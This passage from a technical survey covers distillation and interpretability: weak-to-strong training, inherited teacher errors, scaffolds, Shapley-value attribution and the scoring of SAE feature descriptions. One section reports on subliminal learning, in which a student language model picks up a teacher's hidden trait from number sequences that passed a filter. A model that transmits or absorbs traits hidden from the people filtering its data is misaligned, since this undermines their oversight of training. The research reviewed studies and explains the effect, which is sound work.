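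They also tested directly whether the kind of mistake matters. Teacher and student were both linear probes on the same activations, but the teacher could use only some of the entries. The student could therefore reproduce the teacher exactly, and it was hardly more accurate. The researchers then randomly flipped some correct labels until the set had as many errors as the teacher's labels. A student trained on this set became much more accurate than the labels themselves. When they added random flips to the labels of one restricted teacher, the student recovered roughly that teacher's accuracy. It had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the theory predicts.

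### What has changed since 2023

Later work has mainly clarified when such gains occur. Zeinalpour and Najafi point out that earlier explanations all assumed the student had some advantage, such as more capacity, stronger regularization or early stopping. In their linear setting, the student can outperform the teacher without one. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits that depend on both the teacher's accuracy and its calibration (whether its stated probabilities match how often it is right). Li and Cai warn against choosing or weighting teachers by accuracy alone, because equally accurate teachers can produce very different students.

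In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a small model criticizes a larger model's answer instead of supplying labels, and the larger model then revises the answer. This improved the larger model on reasoning and alignment tasks, though poor critiques reduced the benefit. The larger model can ignore a bad critique, but training it to imitate labels would penalize it for departing from a bad one.

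### Large teachers and small students

Distillation usually goes the other way, from a large teacher model to a small student that takes less compute to run. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), by Stanton and colleagues, found that the student often does not closely copy the teacher. Fidelity was low even when the two had the same architecture, so a lack of capacity could not be the main reason. The paper considers two other causes. The training cases may not be enough to tell a faithful student from an unfaithful one, or the optimization may fail to make the student match the teacher even on the training data.

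*On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) found that distillation fails when the student is too small to mimic its teacher, and that stopping the teacher's training early can help. Closer agreement with the teacher does not always come with higher accuracy. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) compared four teacher–student pairs on small photographs. Accuracy improved mainly in the larger students, although students in all four pairs agreed with their teachers at about the same rate.

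### Counting inherited mistakes

The most detailed count of inherited mistakes comes from particle physics. A jet is a narrow spray of particles from a collision, and the task is to identify jets that come from top quarks. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) trained five small students with each of six teachers, giving 30 pairs. They also trained each student without a teacher. The students had about 200,000 parameters each, mostly around a tenth as many as their teachers. The distillation loss weighted the teacher's probabilities at 70% and the correct labels at 30%.

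The researchers set each model's threshold so that it accepted half of the real top jets, and counted how many of the other jets it wrongly accepted. In all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained alone. It also made far fewer mistakes on jets that the teacher had classified correctly. Two pairs show the range, one with the strongest teacher and one with the weakest:

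| Teacher and student | Mistakes where the teacher was right | Mistakes shared with the teacher | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParT-f.t. and Transformer | 303 alone, 100 distilled | 211 alone, 235 distilled | 514 alone, 335 distilled |
| ParT and LorentzNet | 178 alone, 76 distilled | 311 alone, 378 distilled | 489 alone, 454 distilled |

With the strong teacher, distillation removed 203 mistakes and added 24. With the weak teacher, it removed 102 and added 67, so inherited mistakes cancelled about two thirds of the benefit.

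The Transformer trained alone still shared 211 mistakes with ParT-f.t., presumably because some jets are difficult for any model. Without this comparison, all 235 mistakes that the distilled Transformer shared with ParT-f.t. would have looked inherited. Agarwal and colleagues also found that when two teachers disagreed about a background jet, a student was more likely to accept it wrongly if its own teacher had accepted it. The student had therefore picked up mistakes specific to its teacher.

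Distillation clearly hurt students in one case, the tenth of top jets on which the strongest teacher was least confident in the right answer. The teacher misclassified about half of these jets. Students trained without distillation did better than the teacher on them, and distillation pushed students toward the teacher's mistakes.

Every student of the weakest teacher became more accurate than that teacher, which the researchers attribute partly to the correct labels in the loss. A student that learns feature descriptions from auto-interp labels alone has no separate set of correct labels to learn from.

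### When the teacher does more work than the student

A student can also fall short without copying any mistakes. Many AI systems place a model inside a *scaffold*, a program that calls the model repeatedly and uses its earlier answers to choose the next question. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) asked whether a model can learn to work without one. The teacher was a model plus its scaffold, and the student was a model of the same size trained on records of the teacher's work.

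In experiments with nested brackets and a box-pushing puzzle, students the same size as the original model did not match a teacher that used a search procedure. Fine-tuned students stayed close to the original model's accuracy, and students trained from scratch did worse. More data, longer training and other formats for the records were not enough to match the teacher. Larger students did match it, and a same-size student could match a teacher with a simpler scaffold on familiar kinds of problems.

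The pattern was similar in competition mathematics. A model with 1.7 billion parameters solved 43.6% of the problems when a scaffold called it 85 times, while a student of the same size that answered in a single pass levelled off near 36%. A student with 4 billion parameters closed the gap. Gai and colleagues also prove that, if a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity is true, a network of fixed depth that writes out only a short chain of reasoning cannot reproduce certain searches.

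Labelling systems that test and revise their own feature labels are scaffolds in this sense. A student that writes a description in one pass may be unable to match them, even if every label it learns from is correct. The remedy would then be a larger student or more reasoning steps rather than cleaner labels.

### Traits that come along with the labels

Students can pick up a teacher's habits that are unrelated to whether answers are correct. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) replaced the words in models' responses with their parts of speech and compared the resulting patterns. They examined twelve public models descended from students of DeepSeek-R1. Other groups had trained these models further, ten of them without any new DeepSeek-R1 responses. The method identified DeepSeek-R1 as the source for all twelve. If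 feature descriptions behave similarly, a student may keep its teacher's stock phrases long after it stops learning from the teacher.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a stranger effect called *subliminal learning*. A teacher model is instructed to love cats and then continues sequences of random numbers. The researchers discard every response that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student then names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal, although its training data never mentioned an animal.

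This depends on teacher and student starting from the same weights, or very similar ones. Let θ be the shared starting point and θ + δ the teacher's weights after it has acquired the trait. J describes how small changes in the weights change the outputs on the training inputs, so the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJδ. The component of this step along the teacher's own change δ is proportional to

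δᵀJᵀJδ = ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves toward the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, whatever the inputs are about. The argument fails if the student and teacher start from different weights, because J then no longer links the difference in their outputs to δ.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes an especially clean demonstration with handwritten digits. The teacher learns to recognize digits and has some extra outputs that aren't used for the task. The student learns only to match these extra outputs on images of random noise. It never receives a digit, a label or the teacher's answer about a digit, yet it acquires some of the teacher's ability to recognize digits.

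The mathematical guarantee covers only the first step near the shared starting point, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) emphasizes. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) presents evidence from the digit experiment that the effect continues over many steps. In language models, a single direction in the activations seems to carry the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) removed this direction while the teacher generated its data, and the student acquired almost none of the trait.

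The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied open models fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. One Qwen model normally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4%, but in only about 13% when the researchers left out the standard opening instruction used in training. The effect vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. They could not check this for OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably, because OpenAI does not publish its fine-tuning procedure. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers also destroys the signal.

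Auto-interp students often lack the required shared starting point, because a different and usually larger model writes their labels. The risk is more realistic when one copy of a model learns from another copy's explanations. Filtering those explanations for correctness would not necessarily remove the trait, since the student in the cat experiment picked it up even though the filter left only numbers.

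### Explanations without an answer key

Almost every measurement in these experiments relies on correct answers. Calculating PGR requires them for all three of its terms, and the ceiling also requires a student trained on them. Nobody has a large set of verified feature descriptions to train such a student on, so a PGR for feature descriptions would have to use some substitute for correct answers.

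Removing a teacher's mistakes before training also requires correct answers. In *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) replaced a network that classifies the emotions in tweets with a circuit of readable logical rules. They fitted the circuit only to tweets that the network had classified correctly, because the network was wrong on 17% of its training data. The network's confidence would have been a rough substitute for the correct labels, since it was right on 95% of the tweets where its two most probable answers were far apart in probability and on only 64% of the rest. But Burns and colleagues found that training only on a teacher's most confident labels stopped helping once the labels were about 70% to 80% accurate.

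The tweet experiment also shows that ordinary labels can be the wrong target for an explanation. A circuit meant to explain the network has to explain its mistakes too. Leaving them out may make the circuit better at classifying emotions, but it makes the circuit less informative about when and why the network goes wrong.

The favourable results on language tasks may not carry over either. Burns and colleagues caution that their large models had probably met similar questions and answers during pretraining, so the teacher only had to bring out knowledge they already had. Ordinary text doesn't explain what a particular direction at layer 9 of Llama-3.1-8B represents. A student that starts as a copy of Llama might still have usable knowledge of its own activations, but success at judging film reviews is little evidence for that. The image experiment is somewhat more encouraging because its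 students had learned from many images but had received no labels before AlexNet's.

The comparison with a student trained alone is easier to adapt to interpretability tools. A model that describes directions without training on labels, as in the experiments of Kharlapenko and colleagues, can serve as the undistilled student. Researchers could then check a few hundred features by hand and count how many of the teacher's mistakes each model repeats. For some attribution methods, they can skip the hand check because a computer can calculate the exact score.

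## Attribution methods whose exact answer can be computed

When an attribution score has an exact formula, researchers can check both the teacher's estimate and the student's prediction against it.

### The Shapley value

The best-known score of this kind is the Shapley value, from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. In interpretability, the members are the parts of an input, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image, and the earnings are the target model's output. Researchers call these parts features, but they are different from the features of an SAE.

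Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a review is positive, and the review is "not good". With some of the words missing, its outputs might be:

| Words left in the review | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.3 |
| "good" | 0.9 |
| "not good" | 0.2 |

The words can be added one at a time in either order. If "not" comes first, it lowers the probability by 0.2, and "good" then lowers it by another 0.1. If "good" comes first, it raises the probability by 0.4, and "not" then lowers it by 0.7. A word's Shapley value is its average effect over both orders, which is −0.45 for "not" and +0.15 for "good". The two values add up to −0.30, which equals the output for the full review minus the output for no words.

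For an input with d parts, let v(S) be the output when only the parts in the set S are present. The Shapley value of part i is

φᵢ = (1/d) Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ] / C(d−1, |S|)

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and C(d−1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size as S. Dividing by this number gives every set size the same total weight.

An input of two words requires four runs of the model, and each additional part doubles that number. An input with 20 parts needs more than a million runs, and an image cut into 196 patches would need about 10⁵⁹. For inputs that large, researchers run an estimator for a very long time and use its result in place of the exact answer.

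The answer is also exact only for a given way of removing parts. A researcher can blank out a patch, replace it with an average colour or fill in something plausible, and each choice gives a different v and therefore different Shapley values. When a language model chooses its words at random, v(S) also changes from run to run. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) points out that the usual guarantees, such as the values adding up correctly, assume a model that always gives the same output, and shows which ways of implementing the method keep these guarantees.

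### Estimating the value from samples

The simplest estimator, permutation sampling, draws a few random orders, adds the parts one at a time in each order, and averages the change each part causes. Its errors are random and average to zero.

KernelSHAP, a popular alternative, relies on the fact that the Shapley values also solve a fitting problem. They are the numbers aᵢ that minimize

Σ μ(S) [ v(S) − a₀ − Σ aᵢ ]²

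The outer sum runs over all sets S, and the inner sum runs over the parts in S. The Shapley values give the best approximation of the model by simple addition when each set is weighted by μ(S), which is highest for very small and very large sets. KernelSHAP runs the model on a random sample of sets and solves the problem for those sets. Its estimates have a slight bias that shrinks as the sample grows.

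Both estimators have to start again for each new input. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), for example, explaining one prediction of the language model BERT took 3.47 seconds on average, more than 150 times as long as making the prediction.

### Training without a teacher

*Amortization* means paying most of this cost once, by training a network that outputs all the scores for a new input in a single pass. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, did so without using any Shapley values as labels. They trained the network on the fitting problem itself. If sᵢ(x) is the network's score for part i of input x, the loss is

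L = E[ ( v(S) − v(∅) − Σ sᵢ(x) )² ]

where the sum covers the parts in a randomly drawn set S. Each training step compares the predicted scores with an actual change in the model's output. Suppose the sets come from the right distribution and the scores have to add up to the total change. A flexible enough network with enough data then reaches the lowest loss when its scores equal the exact Shapley values.

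On data about news articles, census respondents and company bankruptcies, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs per case to match the accuracy of one FastSHAP pass. FastSHAP doesn't learn from another method's attributions, so it can't copy their errors, but by default it does rely on a second network that imitates the classifier. Most classifiers can't handle inputs with missing parts, so this network learns to reproduce the classifier's outputs from incomplete inputs and supplies v. If it imitates the classifier poorly, the Shapley values describe the second network instead of the classifier.

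### Learning from noisy estimates

Covert and colleagues returned to ordinary imitation and tested how poor the labels could be. Their target model was an image classifier that divided each image into 196 patches. They ran KernelSHAP on each of 9,469 training images and used the scores as labels. The setting that took the least compute sampled only 512 sets of patches per image. The student started as a copy of the classifier with new output layers and was trained to predict the labels with squared error. For 100 images, they also ran KernelSHAP with a million sets and treated the results as the true scores.

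The student was much more accurate than the labels it had learned from. With labels from 512 sets per image, its error was about the same as that of KernelSHAP with 20,000 sets, roughly forty times as many. More accurate labels produced more accurate students, and the students were more accurate than their labels at every noise level tested. They also did well on images they had not trained on, so they had not simply memorized corrected scores for the training set.

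Training the student also takes computation, so the researchers compared the student with KernelSHAP using equal computation for each. They gave KernelSHAP 2,440 sets per image, its default for 196 patches. The student's labels used only 2,257 sets per image, and the computation saved was used for up to 50 passes through the training data. The student had the lower error with as few as 250 images, and its advantage grew with the size of the dataset.

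Averaging also worked for attribution that measures how much each training example contributes to a classifier's accuracy. Each sample requires training a classifier with and without the example. For a dataset of 50,000 small photographs, estimates from five samples had a correlation of 0.58 with the near-exact values. A student trained on these estimates reached 0.81.

Covert and colleagues also found that their student and FastSHAP had similar errors at equal total computation, with FastSHAP slightly more accurate at the largest computation budget. This suggests a student can learn about as well from a noisy but nearly unbiased teacher as from the target model directly. It is the clearest case in interpretability of a student becoming more accurate than its teacher, as the theory of averaging predicts.

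### Biased labels and unequal scales

The same experiment included SGD-Shapley, a teacher known to be biased, which approaches the solution of the fitting problem in small random steps. Its estimates often had the lowest squared error of the three estimators, but students trained on them were less accurate than the labels they were trained on by all four measures. Students of KernelSHAP and permutation sampling were more accurate than their labels, so squared error was a poor basis for choosing a teacher.

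These students must have made errors in learning the average label that outweighed whatever noise they removed. A student that had learned the average perfectly would keep the labels' bias but not their noise, so it could not do worse than the labels. The bias that Covert and colleagues blame is therefore at most part of the explanation.

Students trained to predict two related scores, Banzhaf values and LIME, had a lower squared error than their labels but were worse at ranking the patches within an image, which matters more to someone reading the explanation. Banzhaf values resemble Shapley values but weight every set equally, and LIME fits a simple approximation of the model around one input. For both, most images have tiny scores and a few have large ones. Squared error depends mainly on those few images, so a student can lower it by predicting their scores accurately and predicting almost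 zero for the rest.

Rescaling each label to the same overall size reversed this for Banzhaf values. The students then ranked patches better than their labels did, but had higher squared error, so whether a student improves on its labels can depend on the measure. For LIME, the ranking improved only modestly, and mainly with the noisier labels. The rescaled labels are slightly biased because the scaling factor comes from a noisy estimate, so a student can sometimes improve on its labels despite a small bias.

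### Attribution for language models

Users of language models often want to know which part of a long document an answer came from. They can find out by ablation, which means removing passages and measuring how much less likely the answer becomes. This requires running the model many times for every answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, trained a very small student to predict the results of ablation.

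The student uses numbers that the model computes anyway. A language model has many attention heads, components that draw information from earlier tokens, and each head gives every earlier token a weight. These weights are unreliable explanations when simply averaged, because some heads attend to tokens that have little to do with the answer. The student therefore learns how far to rely on each head:

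score(i) = Σ θₕ · Aₕ(i)

Here Aₕ(i) is head h's attention to passage i while the model generates the answer, and θₕ is that head's learned coefficient. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so the student has only 1,024 learned coefficients.

To train the attribution method, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and made 32 incomplete versions of each, removing each token with probability one half. They recorded how likely the original answer was in each version, then adjusted the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens rose and fell with these probabilities as closely as possible. This took about 64,000 runs of the model.

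On new examples, the student did about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each example, which takes at least 32 runs each time. The student's calculation takes less than half as long as one run. The student worked about as well after training on general instructions as after training on the task it was tested on. It also worked for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model for which averaged attention performs poorly.

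In one application, the researchers used the scores to delete unimportant passages before the model answered a question. The answers improved more with the student's scores than with those of a separate linear model fitted to 32 ablations. The student also learned from 32 ablations per example, but its training pooled them over 2,000 examples, so averaging seems to have helped here too.

The student was trained and tested against ablations, so the results show that it predicts ablations well, but not whether ablation is the right way to define influence. The student also adds up separate scores, so it cannot represent a case like "not good", where the effect of one word depends on the other.

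*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns scores for attention heads, other components and SAE features. For whole components, it outscored all the gradient-based methods in its comparison on ten tasks. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few model runs are needed to approximate the effect of removing each passage, with a mathematical guarantee. If only a few runs are needed, training a student saves less computation.

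### Predicting what a patch will do

Activation patching also gives an exact answer and needs only one additional run. Li and colleagues trained language models to predict the result. They used sentences such as "Paris is the capital of", followed by a short list of possible answers, and patched one token in one of four blocks of layers. The student received the sentence, the location of the patch and the inserted vector. Its prediction counted as an exact match only if it was right about both whether the most likely answer would change and what the answer would be.

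| Student | Llama-3.1-8B as target | Qwen3-8B as target |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the target | 48.6% | 64.0% |
| Copy of the target, trained without the activation | 45.2% | 59.9% |
| The other model | 41.7% | 54.1% |
| Copy of the target, no training | 3.2% | 5.0% |

Training clearly helped, and each model predicted its own results better than the other model did. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged access to their own internals. But leaving out the activation lowered the students' scores by only 3 to 4 percentage points, and a copy of Llama that never received the inserted vector still did better than Qwen did with it. Most of the advantage must therefore come from something other than reading the vector, perhaps from knowing how Llama tends to answer such questions.

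The location of a patch strongly predicts whether it will change the model's answer. In Li and colleagues' published counts for Llama, patching the last token of the subject in the first eight layers changed the answer in 449 of 478 test cases. Patching a token of the phrase "is the capital of" in the last eight layers changed it in only 22 of 370.

We can use these counts to estimate how well a simple lookup table would do if it predicted the more common training outcome for each combination of token type and block of layers. In predicting whether the answer changes at all, the table would score about 74 on the researchers' measure, an F1 score averaged over both outcomes. Llama, the student model, scored 73.9 without the activation, no better than the table. Access to the activation raised its score by 3.6 points, to 77.5.

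The teacher here gives the exact effect of the patch, so the student cannot be more accurate than the teacher, and the student's fidelity to the teacher is the same as its accuracy. The copy of Llama is wrong in about half the cases that a single patched run would get right.

### Predicting the effect of a hint

In Li and colleagues' other experiment, the student had to predict how the target's answer to a multiple-choice question would change without its hint. The results differ considerably between two versions of the paper. These are the exact-match scores of each model explaining itself, before and after training:

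| Model | Earlier version | February 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.0% → 18.2% | 8.1% → 63.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.2% → 62.7% | 8.9% → 83.4% |

In the earlier version, only Qwen benefited, and Li and colleagues suggested that Llama lacked the ability to do this task. Qwen predicted Llama's answers better than Llama did (33.1% versus 18.2%). In the later version, both models improved a great deal, and Llama predicted its own answers better than Qwen did (63.8% versus 56.7%).

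Llama's hint had changed in the meantime from "Hint: B" to a sentence giving B as the answer to a previous, unrelated question. Qwen's score also rose, even though its hint had not changed, so the new wording cannot be the only reason the scores rose. Llama's earlier failure is therefore only weak evidence that it cannot learn to explain this kind of decision.

Without training, Qwen almost never acknowledged the hint's influence. In the earlier version, it predicted a changed answer in 0.4% of cases, although removing the hint changed its answer in about two thirds. Training corrected much of this error. But a student that starts as a copy of the target can do well by answering the question as if the hint were not there, which requires no knowledge of how the hint affected the computation. A high score therefore shows that the student can predict the target's behaviour, but it is little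 evidence that the student can inspect the target's internals.

### Exact scores can still mislead

In the "not good" example, the Shapley value of "good" is +0.15. But deleting "good" from the full review raises the probability of "positive" from 0.2 to 0.3, so by that measure the word contributes −0.1. Both calculations are exact, but one implies that the word made the review look better and the other that it made the review look worse. However accurate a student becomes, it will reproduce the answer given by the score it was trained on.

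Critics have argued that Shapley values often don't measure what people want to know. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that they do not match what people expect from an explanation and advises using them only in narrow settings where their meaning is clear. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) compares them with a logical definition of relevance, under which a part of the input is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of parts that guarantees the prediction. By this definition, even exact Shapley values can give weight to irrelevant parts and none to relevant ones.

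For example, suppose an alarm rings if there is smoke or heat, and each is present half the time, independently of the other. When there is smoke but no heat, the smoke alone guarantees that the alarm rings, so the absence of heat is irrelevant. If we average over whatever is unknown, the probability of an alarm is 0.75 with no information, 1 given the smoke, 0.5 given only that there is no heat, and 1 given both. The Shapley value of "no heat" is therefore ½(0.5 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = −0.125.

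*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs, Shapley values can score an irrelevant input higher than a relevant one. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces such results to sets of inputs that should not count, and argues that any tool built on Shapley values has the same flaw.

Whether this is an error depends on what the user wants to know. The absence of heat does make an alarm seem less likely to someone who doesn't know about the smoke, and −0.125 reflects that. But the number will mislead someone who wants to know what caused this particular alarm. Covert and colleagues' student would too, because more labels and less noise only bring it closer to the Shapley value.

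### Explanations that encode the prediction

Some methods train a network to pick out the few parts of an input that matter, without any teacher's scores. A selector network chooses a few pixels of an image, and a predictor network predicts the image's class from these pixels alone. L2X and INVASE train the two networks together, so that the selector learns to choose pixels that help the predictor get the class right.

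*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that the selector can learn to signal the digit to the predictor in code, through its choice of pixel. Because the selector receives the whole image, it can recognize the digit and always choose one particular pixel for a 3 and another for a 7. The predictor then only needs to learn which pixel stands for which digit. The highlighted pixel looks like an explanation but reveals nothing about what makes the image a 3. With L2X, a single pixel was enough to classify 96.0% of the digits correctly.

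To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator on randomly chosen pixels, so that it could not learn what the selector's choices meant. Given the pixel chosen by L2X, the evaluator identified the digit only 11.4% of the time, about the rate of random guessing among ten digits. They also proved that the training objective itself can cause this problem. If the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many pixels as classes, the best solution for joint training with a penalty on each selected pixel never selects more than one pixel.

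Joint training can also hide inputs that decide which rule applies. In artificial data, one variable determined which of two formulas produced the answer. The ideal solution for joint training leaves this variable out, because the predictor can infer the formula from the selector's choice of other variables. The jointly trained methods selected it in only 24% to 62% of cases, although it mattered in all of them.

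The remedy is to train the predictor on random selections, independently of the selector. The resulting method, REAL-X, selected the deciding variable every time. On the digits, its own predictor reached 93.8% accuracy using its selections, and the separate evaluator reached 86.7%. Two radiologists ranked four methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays and gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08, against 2.29 for the next best.

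Training a student to imitate fixed Shapley values does not reward such a code, because any departure from the average label raises the student's loss. The risk arises when training rewards an explanation for being useful to another network that can adapt to it.

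## Feature-description models compared with their own training labels

Researchers can check a student's prediction about a patch by running the target model once with the patch applied. They have no correct answer to compare a feature description against, so they test what the description implies, usually which texts should make the feature active. They can run the same test on the teacher's labels and compare the student's descriptions with the labels it was trained on.

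### Four ways to score a description

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, compared several such checks in a July 2024 blog post. Its example is a feature that is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A description of this feature can be too broad ("the word 'stop'") or too narrow ("'stop' after 'don't'").

In *simulation*, a language model reads the description and predicts how active the feature is on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for useless ones. Suppose "stop" occurs ten times in 1,000 tokens, and the feature responds to the five that follow "don't" and the three that follow "won't". The broad description ("stop") then scores 0.89 and the narrow one ("stop" after "don't") scores 0.79. If "stop" occurred 100 times and the feature still responded to only eight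 of them, the broad description would score 0.27. Test texts often come from places where the feature is active, so they resemble the first case. Broad descriptions therefore tend to do well.

*Detection* takes less compute because the language model only decides whether the feature is active somewhere in a text. EleutherAI used 50 texts with the feature and 20 random texts without it. Researchers often report the result as an F1 score, which is high only if the model finds most of the active texts and rarely flags an inactive one. Random texts seldom contain "stop", so the broad description passes again. In a variant called fuzzing, particular tokens are marked and the model judges whether the feature is active on them, but EleutherAI's scoring models were very bad at spotting wrong marks.

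In *generation*, a language model writes new texts that fit the description, and the score is the share of those texts in which the feature is active. The broad description scores poorly because many sentences with "stop" contain neither "don't" nor "won't". The narrow description can get a perfect score even though it leaves out "won't".

A student can score higher than its teacher on any of these three measures, because all of them are based on the target model's activations. But all three can miss a feature's effect on the output. EleutherAI describes a feature in Pythia, a family of small open models, that is active on unrelated function words and punctuation but makes words like "she" and "her" more likely. The correct description is that the feature promotes female pronouns, but this does not help predict where the feature is active. A student that correctly described such effects when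 its teacher did not would therefore get a worse score.

*Reference agreement* measures fidelity by comparing the student's description with the teacher's label. The labels would score 100% by definition, so no student can score higher.

### High agreement in SAEVerbalizer

Meng and colleagues evaluate SAEVerbalizer by reference agreement, using a language model as the judge. Their best student was Gemma 3 27B, trained on 48,000 filtered labels for features at layer 16. It agreed with the reference on 52.3% of 1,000 new features that had passed the same filter, and on 56.1% of 1,000 features that had passed a stricter one. Before training, the model agreed on less than 2% of either set.

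Agreement reached 80.5% on 200 strictly filtered features from the start of the dictionary, the part this SAE's training method prioritizes. With only 1,500 training labels, agreement was 74.0% on these features but 36.4% on the first set. Without further training, the student also worked on a smaller SAE for the same layer. Agreement was much lower in later layers and for smaller students. All these test sets leave out the many features that have no coherent label.

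When the student and the label disagree, the student's description is sometimes better. For one feature, the label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the student wrote "forever". That word was the most active token in every example text, so the student's answer is more precise. Meng et al. hand-picked this case, and agreement rates don't measure how common such cases are. He et al. also first train on Neuronpedia labels, but then switch to a different objective.

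### Good scores on random networks

A description can fit a feature well even if the feature reveals little about what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers. They trained SAEs on these networks, had a language model label the features, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

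For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the random network's scores were about as good as the trained network's. The gap was wider for small models. In a control where each occurrence of a word entered the network as fresh noise, the scores fell nearly to chance. The labels of the random networks therefore described real patterns, but mostly ones already present in the text. Features of random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while features in later layers of the trained network responded to a wider range.

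Heap and colleagues' result means that a student could earn a high average score by naming the tokens that activate simple features, while learning little about the network's more abstract ones. The result does not invalidate comparisons between a student and its labels, since both describe the same features. Heap and colleagues also do not conclude that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models.

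### A narrow win for the student

Li and colleagues ran such a contest for Llama-3.1-8B, with students that receive a feature's direction in place of a word and learn to write its Neuronpedia label. For testing, they held out 50 features from each of 31 layers, 1,550 in all. (Neuronpedia had no features for the remaining layer.)

The evaluation compared the student with three baselines. The first was the untrained model, with a word-definition prompt adapted from Kharlapenko and colleagues. The second copied the label of the most similar direction in the training data. The third was the held-out feature's own Neuronpedia label. In simulation, the student scored 45.1 (correlation multiplied by 100) and the Neuronpedia labels scored 43.3. The student did clearly better than copying the nearest label, so it had learned more than a list of directions and their descriptions.

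A lead of 1.8 points is small, and the simulator was not independent of the labels. Li and colleagues had trained it on Neuronpedia labels too, to predict activity from descriptions. If Neuronpedia regularly describes contrast features as "technical terms", the simulator can learn to associate that phrase with words like "rather than". The wrong label would then score well, and so would a student that repeats it. The student could also benefit if its descriptions use the most typical Neuronpedia phrasing and the simulator handles that phrasing best. The two scores don't show which effect is larger. A simulator trained on other descriptions, or not trained for this purpose at all, would be a better test.

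### Who was wrong when they disagreed

Li and colleagues also had a language model rate how similar each answer was to the label, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then inspected 100 answers rated 0 to look for the source of the disagreement.

| Source of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong, noisy or ambiguous label | 43.5% |
| Clear error by the student | 27% |
| Student error on a feature that is almost never active | 18% |
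| Mistake by the judge | 11% |

The "rather than" feature had one of the bad labels, but the student correctly described the feature as "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts".

Li and colleagues stress that only 27% of the zeros were genuine, unexplained failures. But by their own classification, the rarely active features are also student errors, bringing the total to 45%. The student may also be wrong when the label is bad. Even if the student was right every time the label was bad, and the label was right every time the student erred, bad labels (43.5%) and student errors (45%) would roughly cancel out. The near-tie in simulation is the expected result of such a balance.

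The sample also includes only extreme disagreements. When the student repeats a wrong label, the judge rates the answer 1, so none of these inherited errors appear among the 100 answers. Counting them would require inspecting highly rated answers too.

### Does a model explain itself best?

Li and colleagues propose that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. They call this the *privileged access hypothesis*. If it is true, a student that starts as a copy of the target model is more likely to improve on its teacher.

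Llama-3.1-8B explained its own features better than Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-70B did, although the latter is almost nine times as large. It also learned faster. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, 0.8% of the training set, it reached 71% of its final similarity to the labels and 80% of its final simulation score, while Qwen3-8B reached 35% and 24% of its own final scores, respectively.

However, Llama-3-8B, an earlier release, did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B on the latter's features. The two models have very similar activations on the same text, and the other models also generally did better the more their activations resembled Llama-3.1-8B's. When Li and colleagues first trained a mapping from the smaller Llama's activations to those of the 70-billion-parameter model, the larger model's descriptions of SAE features improved by 14%. The advantage therefore seems to come mainly from sharing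 a coordinate system with the target, which a closely related model can also do.

Results for Gemma support this reading. The base version of Gemma-2-9B scored 43.5% for similarity to the labels when it explained its own features, but the instruction-tuned version scored 57.1% on the same features. Llama scored 34.5%, barely better than copying the nearest label. Being the target model helped less here than being a closely related model that was better trained to follow instructions.

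Meng and colleagues used their translation component to give the 27-billion-parameter student directions from a one-billion-parameter Gemma. The large student agreed with the references slightly more often than a student built from the small model (18.2% against 17.6% on the first test set). When the directions came from a four-billion-parameter Gemma, the student built from that model agreed more often (37.6% against 32.8%).

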